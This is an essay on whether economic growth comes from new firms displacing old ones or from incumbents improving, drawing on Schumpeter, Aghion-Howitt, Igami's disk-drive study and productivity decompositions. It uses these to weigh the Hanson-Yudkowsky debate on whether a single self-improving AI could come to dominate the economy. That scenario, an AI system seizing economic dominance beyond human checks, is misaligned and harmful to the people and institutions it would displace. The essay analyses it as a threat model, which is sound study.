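# Creative destruction: does improvement come from replacing firms or from firms improving themselves, and what would that mean for a single dominant AI?

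## The question: do firms improve, or does the economy replace them?

Creative destruction is growth in which a new product, process or firm makes an existing one obsolete. The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the phrase famous in the 1940s, and economists have argued ever since about how much of modern growth happens this way. Growth can also come from existing firms getting better. A supermarket chain may reorganise its warehouses and serve more customers with the same staff, or a new chain may open across the road and take those customers away. National statistics don't distinguish between the two, because they record only that the country now produces more. Since 2008 the distinction has also figured in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect that an AI system will one day improve itself faster and faster, which they call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics have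 pointed out that firms can also improve themselves, but have never set off this kind of runaway improvement.

A firm consists of intelligent people who can rewrite its procedures, including the procedures for rewriting procedures. They can reorganise its research department, replace its recruiters, or buy better tools for the people who build its tools, and they can put the gains from each change into the next one. Millions of firms have had these powers, some for more than a century, and a few have grown enormous. It is therefore puzzling that none has improved itself so fast and for so long that it left the rest of the economy behind. Most stagnated, sold themselves to a competitor or closed, while the economy around them has kept growing for two centuries.

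### Two levels of improvement

Productivity is output per unit of input. For a bakery, the simplest measure is loaves per hour of work. That measure overstates the progress of a bakery that has only bought a bigger oven, so economists often prefer total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, including the oven. It rises when the bakery makes more bread with the same people and equipment, for instance by running the night shift better.

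An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, an entrant is a firm new to it, and a firm exits when it stops operating there. When an entrant becomes an incumbent is a matter of convention. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), in *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?* (2017), describes a study by the economists Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, who count every firm less than five years old as new. Other studies use different cutoffs, which explains some of their disagreements.

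Firm-level improvement is a rise in the productivity of a surviving firm. Population-level improvement is a rise in the average productivity of all firms because better ones enter or expand and worse ones shrink or exit. The average can rise even if no individual firm improves. Suppose a town has two bakeries, and one makes twice as many loaves per hour of work as the other. Over several years the slower bakery loses customers, lays off its bakers and closes, while the faster one hires those bakers, who adopt its way of working. The town's loaves per hour of work rise as the bakers move, even though neither bakery has changed its recipes, ovens or routines.

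Once the slower bakery has gone, the town's average equals the better bakery's figure and can't rise any further this way. To raise it again, the surviving bakery has to improve, or a third has to open with a better method. So when firms as a group improve, the interesting questions are usually where the better firms came from and whether the old ones could have done what the new ones did.

Established firms can displace competitors too, so creative destruction doesn't always come from new entrants. NBER illustrates creative destruction with a retailer that opens a new store and drives out a competitor. It contrasts this with a retailer that upgrades an outlet it already has, which is an own-product improvement, meaning that a firm betters a product it already sells. But the retailer that opens the new store may itself be fifty years old, so a study that measures creative destruction is not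 necessarily measuring the contribution of young firms.

The other complication is that a firm's improvements can originate elsewhere. If a bakery becomes more productive by copying a rival's night shift or buying an oven that an engineering company has redesigned, this counts as firm-level improvement, even though others did the inventing. A firm may improve every year and still get nearly all of its gains from other people's ideas.

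### How firms came into the argument about AI

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s for what might happen once a machine could design better machines. The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks such ideas into three components: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. In the best-known version, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and it grows as a system uses its abilities to improve those same abilities, a process called recursive self-improvement.

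In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson compared this idea to an imaginary company, UberTool, while debating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints their posts ("foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement). UberTool makes tools. Some tools help people improve other tools, and this can form a loop in which each round of improvement speeds up the next. UberTool plans to find an especially tight loop, keep its main improvements to itself, and use them to help its own developers until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. If not much would, he asked, why should the same plan become believable when a small team of AI minds, or a single one, carried it out?

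Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and who led a skilled team working on this. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and working hypertext. But its tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need, besides a few key ideas, "thousands of small insights", which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives the same account of innovation and extends it to corporations. In this account, cars and companies alike tend to improve more when more people use them. On this view the economy outpaces any firm in it because it contains many more people making small corrections.

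The Engelbart story is weak evidence. It involves one team that ran out of money, so it can't show what a well-funded team would have achieved, and Hanson's opinion that even a glimpse of modern software would have made little difference is a guess. The broader record is stronger evidence, since no tool company has done what UberTool plans to do.

Yudkowsky did not dispute that record. He agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool because, he argued, a firm produces so little of its own progress. Suppose a firm creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside. If it becomes 50 per cent better at creating progress, its total rate of progress rises by only half a per cent, so its gains do little to speed up further gains. A mind that could do the outside world's intellectual work itself would not be limited in this way.

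Yudkowsky also thought that a firm's self-improvement loop doesn't reach the part that matters, because engineers with better software still think with the same brains. He illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, cumulative earnings grow in a straight line, *y = mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* the number of years. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, earnings grow exponentially, *dy/dt = my*, where *m* is now the interest rate. More generally, he proposed taking whatever function *f* describes progress over time, *y = f(t)*, and asking what happens when progress itself drives the function, *dy/dt = f(y)*.

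Yudkowsky's example was the chip maker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design computers. He guessed that giving them machines from ten years earlier or later would change the time computing power took to double, then eighteen months, by about a month. If the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips, each doubling would make them think twice as fast. The next doubling would take nine months, the one after that four and a half, and the equation would reach infinity in a finite time. He said this would not happen and that he offered it to show how much the shape of the curve depends on what the feedback loop includes. He also accepted that a loop can stop producing gains. A compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) can gain some speed once by optimising its own code, but never gain any more.

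Hanson found the mathematics too easy, because growth theory is full of loops in which two things speed each other up. Larger populations have more inventors, and cheaper transport allows more specialisation, which improves transport. These loops usually produce steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate, because people make the easiest improvements first and the later ones are harder. Yudkowsky answered that many of the diminishing returns in human economies come from poor incentives, the difficulty of running large organisations, and interference by regulators and tax collectors. He did not see why a single mind should have any of these problems. But Hanson's point about easy improvements would apply to a single mind too. How quickly those improvements run out is an empirical question that neither of them could settle in 2008.

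By the end, Hanson thought the main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether rapid growth would happen inside one project or across many. He pictured a large community of AI developers who followed common standards and shared most of what their systems learned. Such an industry might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

That picture doesn't require anyone to go out of business. In 2008 Hanson mainly argued that improvement is collective, and a collective can improve through trade and copying as well as by replacing its weaker members. Yudkowsky was the one who brought up replacement, remarking that a single AI might give up a mistaken theory without having to be "replaced by a new generation of grad students", as he thought human scientists sometimes must be. Hanson's argument that old, heavily adapted systems decay and must be replaced by new ones is separate,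 and it changes what the dispute is about.

### Three claims to keep apart

Anyone who reasons from the death of firms to the limits of AI probably relies on three claims. Each needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

The turnover claim holds that much of past economic growth came from new firms and products displacing old ones. Economists can test it against records of what firms produced and whom they employed, and they disagree. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, in work that NBER describes, conclude that American growth has come more from established firms improving their own products than from this displacement.

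The ageing claim is that an individual system, such as a firm, loses the ability to adapt further as it adapts to its circumstances over the years. Hanson calls this rot. Testing the claim requires following firms as they grow older to find out whether they change less readily than before, and why.

The last claim, the necessity claim, is that improvement stops if firms are no longer replaced. This claim matters most for a single dominant AI, by which I mean one AI system, or one set of copies with one goal, that faces no rival able to displace it. There are few clean historical tests of it, because few economies have gone long without any new firms or outside competition.

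Turnover could account for most past growth without being necessary for it. In the town with the bakeries, a newcomer opens in spring with a better method and bankrupts the old firm, which had planned to adopt the same method in autumn. Anyone measuring the town's productivity would correctly credit the whole gain to the newcomer. But if the town had banned new bakeries, it would have had the same gain six months later. It is very hard to learn from the records how often old firms would have caught up, because they closed first. Conversely, if incumbents improve their products only because they fear newcomers, entrants may contribute little to measured growth and still be indispensable to it.

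Turnover does not show that firms become less inventive as they age. If twenty people open bakeries in the same year, each with a different idea, the best of them will often beat whatever an old bakery tried that year, even if most of the new ideas are bad and the old bakery is as inventive as ever. The old bakery loses because it made one attempt and the newcomers made twenty. If turnover happens for this reason rather than because of ageing, the consequences for a dominant AI are quite different, since it might be able to run twenty experiments itself and keep the one that worked.

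Even if firms do age, that doesn't show that improvement without replacement must stop, because ageing might only slow it. A firm can also improve by replacing much of itself while it goes on existing, for example by retiring managers, scrapping machines, or closing one division and opening another. Anyone who claims that improvement requires replacement therefore has to specify whether the whole system must be replaced or only its parts. If replacing parts is enough, a dominant AI could meet the requirement by rebuilding itself piece by piece, without ever facing a rival.

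## How a new firm displaces an old one

When a newcomer with a better method bankrupts an established firm, the old firm has usually had some chance to adopt the method first. It may have been unable to change, or it may have been able to but had less to gain than the newcomer did. Economists have worked out this difference in gains in some detail, and their reasoning doesn't require old firms to be slow or badly run. It starts with Joseph Schumpeter, who gave two different accounts of who innovates.

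### Schumpeter's two innovators

Schumpeter published *The Theory of Economic Development* in German in 1911, and an English edition followed in 1934. The book begins with an economy in which every firm makes what it made last year, sells it to the same customers and just covers its costs. Growth starts when somebody combines existing resources in a new way, for example to make a new good, use a new method, open a new market, tap a new source of materials or reorganise an industry. Schumpeter called the person who does this an entrepreneur. The entrepreneur need not be an inventor or be rich, and borrows from banks to hire workers and buy materials away from existing firms. A successful venture earns a profit until imitators compete it away.

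In this account the innovators are mostly newcomers. Schumpeter pointed out that the owners of stage-coaches did not generally build the railways. He thought that running a familiar business and launching an unfamiliar one take different kinds of people, and that established firms are full of the first kind.

Three decades later Schumpeter had changed his mind. He wrote *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) partly to answer economists who believed that giant firms had spoiled an economy that once worked well. He replied that total output had grown no more slowly since the 1890s, when very large firms became common in manufacturing. The hours a worker needed to earn the same goods seemed to have fallen faster than before. He traced the most conspicuous improvements to "the doors of the large concerns". Even in farming, where producers were small, he gave much of the credit to the big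 companies that made the machinery.

The phrase "creative destruction" comes from this book, a page after the remark about large concerns. Many people now associate it with start-ups, though that association fits Schumpeter's 1911 account better. He thought that competition from new goods, methods and forms of organisation, such as the aeroplane's challenge to the mail-coach, mattered far more than competition over price, because it threatens a firm's existence, not just its margins. In his example of a neighbourhood of small shops with similar habits, another small shop changes little, but a large organisation such as a department store, chain store or supermarket can wipe out the whole arrangement.

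Schumpeter thought that competition from new products and new kinds of business "disciplines before it attacks". A firm that is alone in its field may behave as if it had rivals, because it knows that a new product could appear. But a threat improves only the firms that can respond to it. Schumpeter made an exception for small shopkeepers, who may see that a supermarket is coming but can't get their costs low enough to copy it.

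Schumpeter's defence of large firms followed from this. He argued that changing technology makes investment risky, so firms will invest only if patents, secrecy or high prices protect them for a while. He compared these protections to brakes, which let cars travel faster. He believed that big firms had better methods, better access to money and often better people. In manufacturing, he wrote, a monopoly was "no cushion to sleep on", since only an alert firm could keep one. Later in the book he predicted that salaried teams of specialists would make innovation routine and leave the entrepreneur with little to do.

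Schumpeter was careful not to overstate the advantages of size, which he called neither necessary nor sufficient, and he admitted that a universal system of cartels might sabotage all progress. His historical evidence shows that output kept growing while giant firms dominated manufacturing, but not whether it would have grown faster without them. Economists still cite his 1934 and 1942 books for opposite views. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) cites the 1934 edition for the idea that firms get worse at research as they grow larger and older, and the 1942 book for the idea that accumulated research gives them an advantage.

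### What each side stands to gain

In the 1942 chapters that also circulate separately as *Creative Destruction* (1950), Schumpeter answers critics of big business, who often argued that a large firm would suppress any invention that made its own factories obsolete. If a firm owns a patent whose use would force it to scrap its plant, it can't recover the money already spent on the plant. A manager who wants the highest future income will therefore ignore that money and adopt the new method if he expects it to earn more than the old one. He may still wait if better machines arrive every year, since it would be foolish to rebuild the factory each time, and an outsider could mistake this sensible waiting for suppression.

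In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared the value of an invention to a monopolist with its value to someone who has no business to lose. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from an old product, and a new product would earn 160 but make the old one worthless. The monopolist would gain only 60 a year by introducing it, while an outsider would gain the full 160. If development costs 100 a year, the outsider will go ahead and the monopolist won't, even though the monopolist's managers have calculated correctly. Economists call this the replacement effect, and they call the loss of sales from the old product cannibalisation.

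In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that, unlike Arrow's, faces the risk that another firm will introduce the product. They assumed that a rival will get the patent if the incumbent doesn't, and that the two firms will then share the market. Say the incumbent earns 100 a year alone and each firm would earn 30 after entry. The rival will pay up to 30 a year for the patent, while the incumbent will pay up to 70 to keep the rival out. The incumbent outbids the rival because two competing firms together earn less than a monopolist. Since the incumbent's aim is to prevent entry, it may leave the patent unused and so keep its position without improving anything.

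The two arguments differ mainly in what happens if the incumbent does nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a rival will bring out the product in that case. Let *M₁* be the incumbent's present profit, *M₂* its profit if it introduces the product itself, and *D* its profit if the rival does. Its gain from innovating is

*M₂ − [(1 − p)M₁ + pD]*.

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its old product and would earn 120 from a new one. If a rival introduced the new product instead, the rival would earn 50 and the incumbent 30. With no threat of entry, the incumbent gains only 20 by introducing the product, so the rival has a stronger incentive. If the rival is certain to enter unless the incumbent acts first, the incumbent gains 90 and has the stronger incentive. The incentives are equal when the probability of entry is about 0.43. An established firm may therefore be reluctant to innovate for years,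 then innovate aggressively once it takes a rival seriously, without any change in its abilities.

The size of the improvement also matters. If the new product makes the old one worthless, *D* is zero and the rival would earn as much from it as the incumbent would, say 160. The incumbent's gain then rises from 60 when *p* is zero to 160 when *p* is one, so its incentive to innovate can match the rival's but never exceed it. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum showed that in this case the incumbent invests less than the rival if nobody knows when the research will succeed, because the sooner the incumbent succeeds, the sooner it loses its present profits. This suggests that established firms will defend themselves well against modest improvements and badly against very large ones.

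### Leadership as a temporary prize

For fifty years economists had no precise model of how firms displacing one another could produce growth across a whole country. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published one in 1992, and their work on creative destruction won them a share of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics (VoxEU, 2025). The simplest version has four steps.

1. Some number of workers, *n*, do research, and everyone else makes goods. Each researcher has a chance λ of making a breakthrough in a given year, so breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of λ*n* a year.
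2. Each breakthrough multiplies productivity by a factor γ. Its maker becomes the only supplier of the best version and earns a profit, π, every year until the next breakthrough ends the lead.
3. The lead is worth *V* = π/(*r* + λ*n*), where *r* is the interest rate. The owner discounts future profits for the usual reason, that money later is worth less than money now, and again for the risk of displacement.
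4. Workers go into research until its expected reward, λ times the value of the next lead, equals the wage they could earn by making goods.

Output then grows at an average rate of λ*n* ln γ. If breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year and each raises productivity by 20 per cent, growth is 0.1 × ln 1.2, or about 1.8 per cent a year. The average firm leads for ten years. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that lead is worth about 6.7 years of profit, while a permanent monopoly would be worth 20. If breakthroughs come twice as often, growth doubles, but the average lead lasts five years and is worth four years of profit.

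The last two figures show a tension in the model. People do research to win a lead, but other people's research makes that lead less valuable, so fewer people do research today if they expect a lot of it tomorrow. Growth still continues at a steady rate because when researchers leave, leads last longer and research becomes attractive again.

The leader does no research. Suppose its present lead is worth 100 and the next will be worth 120, since profits rise with productivity. An outsider who makes the next breakthrough gains 120, but the leader would gain only 20 because it would be replacing its own lead. Outsiders keep entering research until a breakthrough costs about 120, so the leader would lose about 100 on each one. This is an extreme form of Arrow's replacement effect, because each new version makes the old one worthless and the leader is no better at research than anyone else.

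Displacement accounts for all growth in this model. That follows from the assumptions about incentives, so the model isn't evidence that displacement accounts for most growth in real economies. In the model, a firm that has led for thirty years is as likely to lose its position next year as one that has led for a year. About one leader in seven lasts more than twenty years, purely by luck.

The growth formula also does not depend on who makes the breakthroughs. If one firm did all the research, at the same rate and with the same results, output would grow just as fast and no firm would displace another. Whether that firm would choose to do as much research depends on how patient it is. With the figures above, the next breakthrough would permanently raise the profit of a monopolist that could never lose its position by 20 per cent. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that gain is worth four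 years of present profit to the monopolist, while the same breakthrough is worth eight years to an outsider. At 2 per cent, it is worth ten years to both. Below 2 per cent, the permanent monopolist values the breakthrough more, because it keeps the gain for good while an outsider soon loses it. The monopolist's advantage would be larger if the calculation included later breakthroughs that build on this one.

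In Aghion and Howitt's model, an outsider ignores the loss to the displaced leader, which encourages too much research. The outsider also ignores the benefit to later researchers, who start from the improved version, and this leads to too little. Depending on which effect is larger, an economy with free entry may grow too fast or too slowly.

Real companies with successful products do run research laboratories, so models had to drop the assumption that the leading firm does no research. In 2004 Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum modelled a firm as a collection of products. The more products it has, the more know-how it can put into research. A successful project improves a product picked at random from the whole economy, and that product almost always belongs to another firm. The firm therefore takes over a rival's market without harming its own, and the replacement effect disappears. Other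 firms take its products in the same way, and it closes when it loses the last one.

Suppose that established firms capture products at a rate of 0.07 a year for each product they own, and new firms at a rate of 0.03. Each product still changes hands once in ten years on average, and if each breakthrough improves a product by 20 per cent, the economy still grows at 1.8 per cent a year. But new firms now make only 30 per cent of the breakthroughs. Every firm eventually closes as long as new firms keep entering, though a newcomer with one product lasts about seventeen years on average, since it may win others before it loses the first.

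In Klette and Kortum's model, established firms as well as new ones can displace others. The model shows that a theory can accommodate almost any split between old and new firms. It leaves out firms' improvements to their own products, since its firms grow only at one another's expense. Later models, including one by Daron Acemoglu and Dan Cao, let incumbents improve their own products while entrants try to replace them. Measurement is needed to determine which mixture describes a real economy.

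### Why old disk-drive makers were late

The hard disk drive, which stores a computer's files, shows these incentives well because the industry changed its products so often. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the standard disk shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and then 2.5. Each change required new designs and assembly lines and brought in new companies. Clayton Christensen made the industry famous in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), his book on why successful firms so often miss the next technology.

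Igami assembled records of 178 disk drive manufacturers from DISK/TREND Reports, an annual trade publication. Over the four changes in drive size, only about half of the established makers produced the next generation. Those that did started about two years later than the new firms, and the others gradually disappeared as demand for the old drives fell.

Igami then examined the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998, when both sizes went into desktop computers and competed for the same buyers. An established maker might have delayed because new drives would take sales from its old ones, or because it was worse at developing them. The wish to enter before its rivals would have encouraged it to move sooner. Because all three influences were present at once, comparing early and late adopters could not separate them, so Igami estimated a model of the whole industry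 and removed one influence at a time.

Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched from one drive size to the other, and so how much an incumbent would lose to its own new product. From these estimates he calculated manufacturing costs and the yearly profit each type of firm would earn against any number of competitors. In his model, an incumbent could decide each year to leave the industry, continue as before or pay a one-off cost to start making the new drives, while a potential entrant could pay to come in or give up. Each firm tried to anticipate what the others would do. He then looked for the one-off costs that best explained firms' actual choices.

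His 2013 draft measures the incumbents' lag as the gap between the percentages of entrants and incumbents that had adopted the new drives, averaged over the early years.

| Simulation | Incumbents' lag (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Industry as estimated | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No attempt to forestall rivals | 16.5 |
| Same adoption cost for incumbents and entrants | 51.7 |

To remove cannibalisation, Igami split each incumbent into two independent companies, one selling the old drives and the other free to launch new ones without regard to sales of the old. This roughly halved the lag. In the version published four years later, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), he attributed at least 57 per cent of the gap to cannibalisation.

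The estimates also suggest that established makers could adopt the new drives for less than half of what it cost newcomers, 1.99 against 4.60 in the model's units. On this reading, they were late despite being better placed to change. But Igami noted that an entrant's cost includes the cost of getting into the industry, and that a firm recovers 4.00 of it on leaving. If only the remaining 0.60 is the cost of innovating, newcomers may have been better at it, and the incumbents' 1.99 could include some of the sluggishness that other researchers see in old firms. The model also assumes that every firm correctly foresaw how demand would develop, which rules out the possibility that managers at the old companies misjudged the small drives.

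In the simulation, the yearly chance that an incumbent would adopt the new drives rose to 37 per cent in 1988, just before the market began to grow quickly, and then fell to 1 per cent. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and one more could not expect to recover its costs. An incumbent that had good reasons to delay in 1985 could therefore find, a few years later, that it was no longer worth starting at all.

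Igami also simulated a version of history with almost no newcomers. In 1986 a Scottish manufacturer, Rodime, obtained a patent on the idea of a 3.5-inch drive, and American appeal courts ruled against some of its claims only in the mid-1990s. The simulation assumed that the authorities had announced before 1981 that only the first firms to adopt the new drives would ever have the right to make them. Because waiting now meant exclusion, seven of the eleven incumbents adopted the drives immediately, and no entrant got in.

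This counts against the idea that the industry needed new firms in order to change. It doesn't show that competition was unnecessary, because eleven incumbents were still racing one another. Without new firms, society as a whole came out 0.5 per cent ahead up to 1998, because fewer firms paid for the same development work, but buyers were 14 per cent worse off. With Igami's figure for later years included, the total benefit without new firms is about $218 billion, against $230 billion in the industry as he estimated it. The new firms had duplicated a lot of spending, but they also kept prices down long after the transition.

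### Whether more rivals mean more innovation

In Aghion and Howitt's first model, anything that reduces a leader's profit also reduces the reward for research, so fiercer competition should slow growth. During the 1990s, several studies of British firms found the opposite. In 2005, Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues tried to reconcile theory and evidence with a model in which firms improve step by step, so a firm that has fallen behind must catch up with its rival before overtaking it.

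Suppose a firm with a clear technical lead earns 100, a firm that lags behind earns nothing, and two level firms earn 40 each. A level firm gains 60 by pulling ahead. If competition becomes fiercer, so that level firms earn only 10 each, pulling ahead is worth 90. Fiercer competition therefore pushes level firms to innovate, because staying level earns them less. A lagging firm, however, may stop trying, because catching up now brings it only 10 instead of 40.

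The overall effect depends on how many industries have evenly matched firms. Most do when competition is mild, because laggards have good reason to catch up and firms that are level have little reason to break away, so more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, many industries consist of a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition reduces innovation. Innovation should therefore rise and then fall as competition increases, forming an inverted U. The five economists found this shape when they compared profit margins with patents, weighted by citations from later patents, for about 300 British companies between 1973 and 1994.

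In this model firms improve themselves because they have rivals, and nobody needs to go out of business.

Later tests have not consistently found the same curve. In 2012 Juan Correa returned to the British data and concluded that more competition went with more innovation until the early 1980s, but he found no relationship after that. Aamir Hashmi's 2013 study of American manufacturers found that more competition went with slightly less innovation. He suggested that firms within British industries may have been more evenly matched than those within American ones, in which case the same theory could explain both results. That is possible, but a theory that fits a rising line, a falling line and a curve is hard to refute. A more basic problem, which Wesley Cohen raised in a 2010 survey that Igami discusses, is that innovation changes how many firms an industry has, so a correlation between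 the two doesn't show which caused which.

Igami and Uetake (2016) studied the twenty years in which disk-drive manufacturers bought one another and about a dozen global producers became three, using a model in which mergers and innovation affect each other. They found that the relationship between competition and innovation formed a plateau instead of an inverted U. Their simulations suggested that the authorities should block mergers once five or fewer firms remain. Blocking them earlier gives owners who cannot win less reason to invest, because part of a disk-drive company's value is the prospect of selling it to a competitor.

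## Measuring how much growth comes from entry and exit

Models of creative destruction allow almost any division of growth between old firms and new ones, so economists have turned to the records that statistical offices keep on individual factories and shops. In the United States, more than one job in ten disappears each year and more than one in ten is new. About nine-tenths of this movement of jobs happens within narrow industries, from one steelmaker to another, say, rather than from steel to software. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, asked how much of the rise in productivity comes from this movement. Earlier studies had attributed anywhere from 23 to 100 per cent of growth in total factor productivity to improvement inside surviving producers. Some of the spread reflected different countries and periods, and some came from differences in how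 the studies calculated the shares.

### Five terms

Most of these records describe plants. A plant is a single factory, shop or office, and one firm may own many. An industry's productivity, *P*, is the average of its plants' productivities, *p*, with each plant counted in proportion to its share, *s*, of the industry's output or workforce. If 0 marks the start of a period and 1 the end, Foster and colleagues write the change in the average as

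Δ*P* = Σ*s*₀Δ*p* + Σ(*p*₀ − *P*₀)Δ*s* + ΣΔ*p*Δ*s* + Σ*s*₁(*p*₁ − *P*₀) − Σ*s*₀(*p*₀ − *P*₀).

The first three sums cover plants that operate in both years, the fourth covers plants that open in between, and the last covers plants that close.

1. The within term is improvement inside surviving plants. It multiplies each plant's gain by the share the plant had at the start, as if no customers had moved.
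2. The between term is positive when surviving plants that were better than average at the start gain share, even if none of them changes its methods.
3. The cross term is positive when the plants that improve also grow, and negative when they improve while shrinking.
4. The entry term is positive when new plants are more productive than the industry was at the start.
5. The exit term is positive when the plants that close were less productive than the industry was at the start.

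Adding the last two terms gives net entry. An older formula left out the benchmark *P*₀, so new plants always seemed to raise productivity, however unproductive they were.

Suppose an industry has two firms, each with half the market. Firm A has a productivity of 1.0 and firm B has a productivity of 0.8, so the average is 0.90. Five years later B has closed, A has 60 per cent of the market and a productivity of 1.05, and a newcomer, C, has the other 40 per cent and a productivity of 1.2. The average is now 1.11. A's own improvement adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, its larger share adds 0.01, and the cross term adds 0.005. Entry contributes 0.4 × (1.2 − 0.9) = 0.12 and exit contributes 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.05. Net entry, the sum of these two, therefore accounts for 0.17 of the 0.21 rise.

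Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, object to this benchmark because a plant that opened last year is compared with the industry as it stood five years ago, so a newcomer can beat it just by keeping up with everyone else. Melitz and Polanec instead compare entrants with survivors at the end of the period and closing firms with survivors at the start. In the example, C is measured against A's 1.05 and B against A's 1.0. A third method, which Foster and colleagues also tried, compares both entrants and closing firms with the average of the industry's starting and final productivity levels.

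| Contribution to the rise of 0.21 | Starting benchmark | Averaged benchmark | Melitz and Polanec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Entry | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Exit | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Net entry | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Here the choice hardly affects net entry, because C is well ahead of A. It matters much more in the usual case, where newcomers are only about as good as existing firms.

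### American factories

Foster and colleagues applied their formula to the US Census of Manufactures for 1977 and 1987. Total factor productivity rose by about 10 per cent over the decade. Improvement within surviving plants accounted for 48 per cent of that rise, the cross term for 34 per cent and net entry for 26 per cent, while the between term subtracted 8 per cent. With the averaged benchmark, the within-plant share rose to 65 per cent and the net entry share was 25 per cent.

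The difference in the within term comes partly from mistakes in the data. If a clerk overstates a factory's output for 1987, the factory looks both larger and more productive, which inflates the cross term and reduces the within term. Averaging each plant's share over the two years dampens the error, but it also moves half of any real cross effect into the within term. Net entry barely depends on the choice of method, so economists have quoted its share of about 25 per cent more often than any other figure.

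American steelmaking is an example of improvement within plants. During the 1970s and 1980s, it moved from huge integrated works towards much smaller mini-mills. New mills opened and old ones closed, but many of the old plants also re-equipped and cut their workforces. The average steelworker's plant had 7,000 employees in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Output per hour rose by about 30 per cent between 1977 and 1987. The within term accounts for 93 per cent of that rise, and the cross term is minus 23 per cent because plants improved while they shrank. Net entry and shifts among the surviving plants make up the remaining 30 per cent.

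Foster and colleagues thought it significant that net entry contributed more to growth than its share of activity. Plants that opened during the decade made 21 per cent of output in 1987, and plants that closed had made 22 per cent in 1977. If plants had opened and closed at random, net entry would have contributed about that much of the growth, but it contributed 26 per cent.

Melitz and Polanec's criticism bears on this comparison. Imagine an industry in which every firm is equally productive and improves by 10 per cent in five years, while a fifth of the market passes from closing firms to new ones that are exactly as good as the rest. The industry would have improved just as much without any turnover. The starting benchmark attributes 2 of the 10 points to entry, while Melitz and Polanec's method attributes none. Random turnover should not count as a source of growth, so the interesting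 part of the American figure is the few points above 21.

The published averages allow a rough check. If the average productivity of surviving plants in 1977 is set at 1.00, the plants that would close averaged 0.96. In 1987 survivors averaged 1.10 and new plants 1.09. With Melitz and Polanec's comparison, net entry's share of growth falls from 26 per cent to about 6, and all of that 6 comes from the closing of weak plants. Because the averages are rounded to two decimal places, the lower figure could easily be 3 or 9. For output per hour, on which new plants lag further behind survivors, the share falls from 29 per cent to about 11.

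Melitz and Polanec's own data cover Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, after the government had freed prices, privatised state firms and made it easier to start a business. Of the 4,580 firms in their 2000 sample, 1,903 were new since 1995. Output per worker rose by about half.

| Net entry's share of productivity growth (%) | Starting benchmark | Melitz and Polanec's comparison |
|---|---|---|
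| US plants, 1977–87, total factor productivity | 26 | about 6 |
| US plants, 1977–87, output per hour | 29 | about 11 |
| Slovenian firms, 1995–2000, total factor productivity | 26 | 6 |
| Slovenian firms, 1995–2000, output per worker | 32 | 11 |

Slovenia's new firms produced less per worker than the survivors in every year, so they lowered the average. They were catching up, but the survivors were improving too, and comparing new firms with the starting benchmark credited them with the survivors' improvement. Melitz and Polanec also found that a quarter of the growth in output per worker came from customers and workers moving to the more productive surviving firms, more than double what older methods showed. This shift is also an improvement at the level of the population, but it doesn't require any firm to open or close.

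Melitz and Polanec describe the surviving firms' contribution as the growth that would have occurred without entry and exit. This is arithmetically correct, but it describes what would actually have happened only if the survivors would have improved just as much with no new firms to copy or compete with. That seems doubtful in a country that had just opened its markets.

### How long the window is

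The share of growth that economists attribute to entry also depends on how many years pass between the two measurements. In the United States, plants that opened or closed accounted for 1 or 2 per cent of employment over one year and more than a quarter over ten. Output per worker in new plants was 3 per cent higher than in closing plants over one year and 42 per cent higher over ten.

Part of this gap comes from selection, since the worst new plants close quickly and drop out of the comparison, and the rest comes from learning. Foster and colleagues followed the plants that opened between 1972 and 1977. In 1977, those that would last until 1987 were about 1.7 per cent less productive than older plants, after allowing for differences between industries. By 1987 they were 1.8 per cent more productive.

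This makes it hard to tell whether improvement comes from replacement. A factory that opened in 1978 and improved for nine years counts as an entrant in the 1987 figures, so all of its progress is attributed to entry. The longer the window, the more firm-level improvement is counted as turnover. When Foster and colleagues split the decade in two, net entry accounted for 25 per cent of growth in 1977–82 and 14 per cent in 1982–87. The average, weighted by the growth in each half, is about 17 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the same industries when the decade is measured in one step.

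Recessions affect the figures too. Net entry's share was smallest during the recovery of the mid-1980s and reached 35 per cent in 1987–92, when growth was slow again. Existing factories look less productive in a slump because they run below capacity, and more productive when orders return. A large share for net entry can therefore simply reflect weak productivity growth among existing factories.

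### Countries that grow fast

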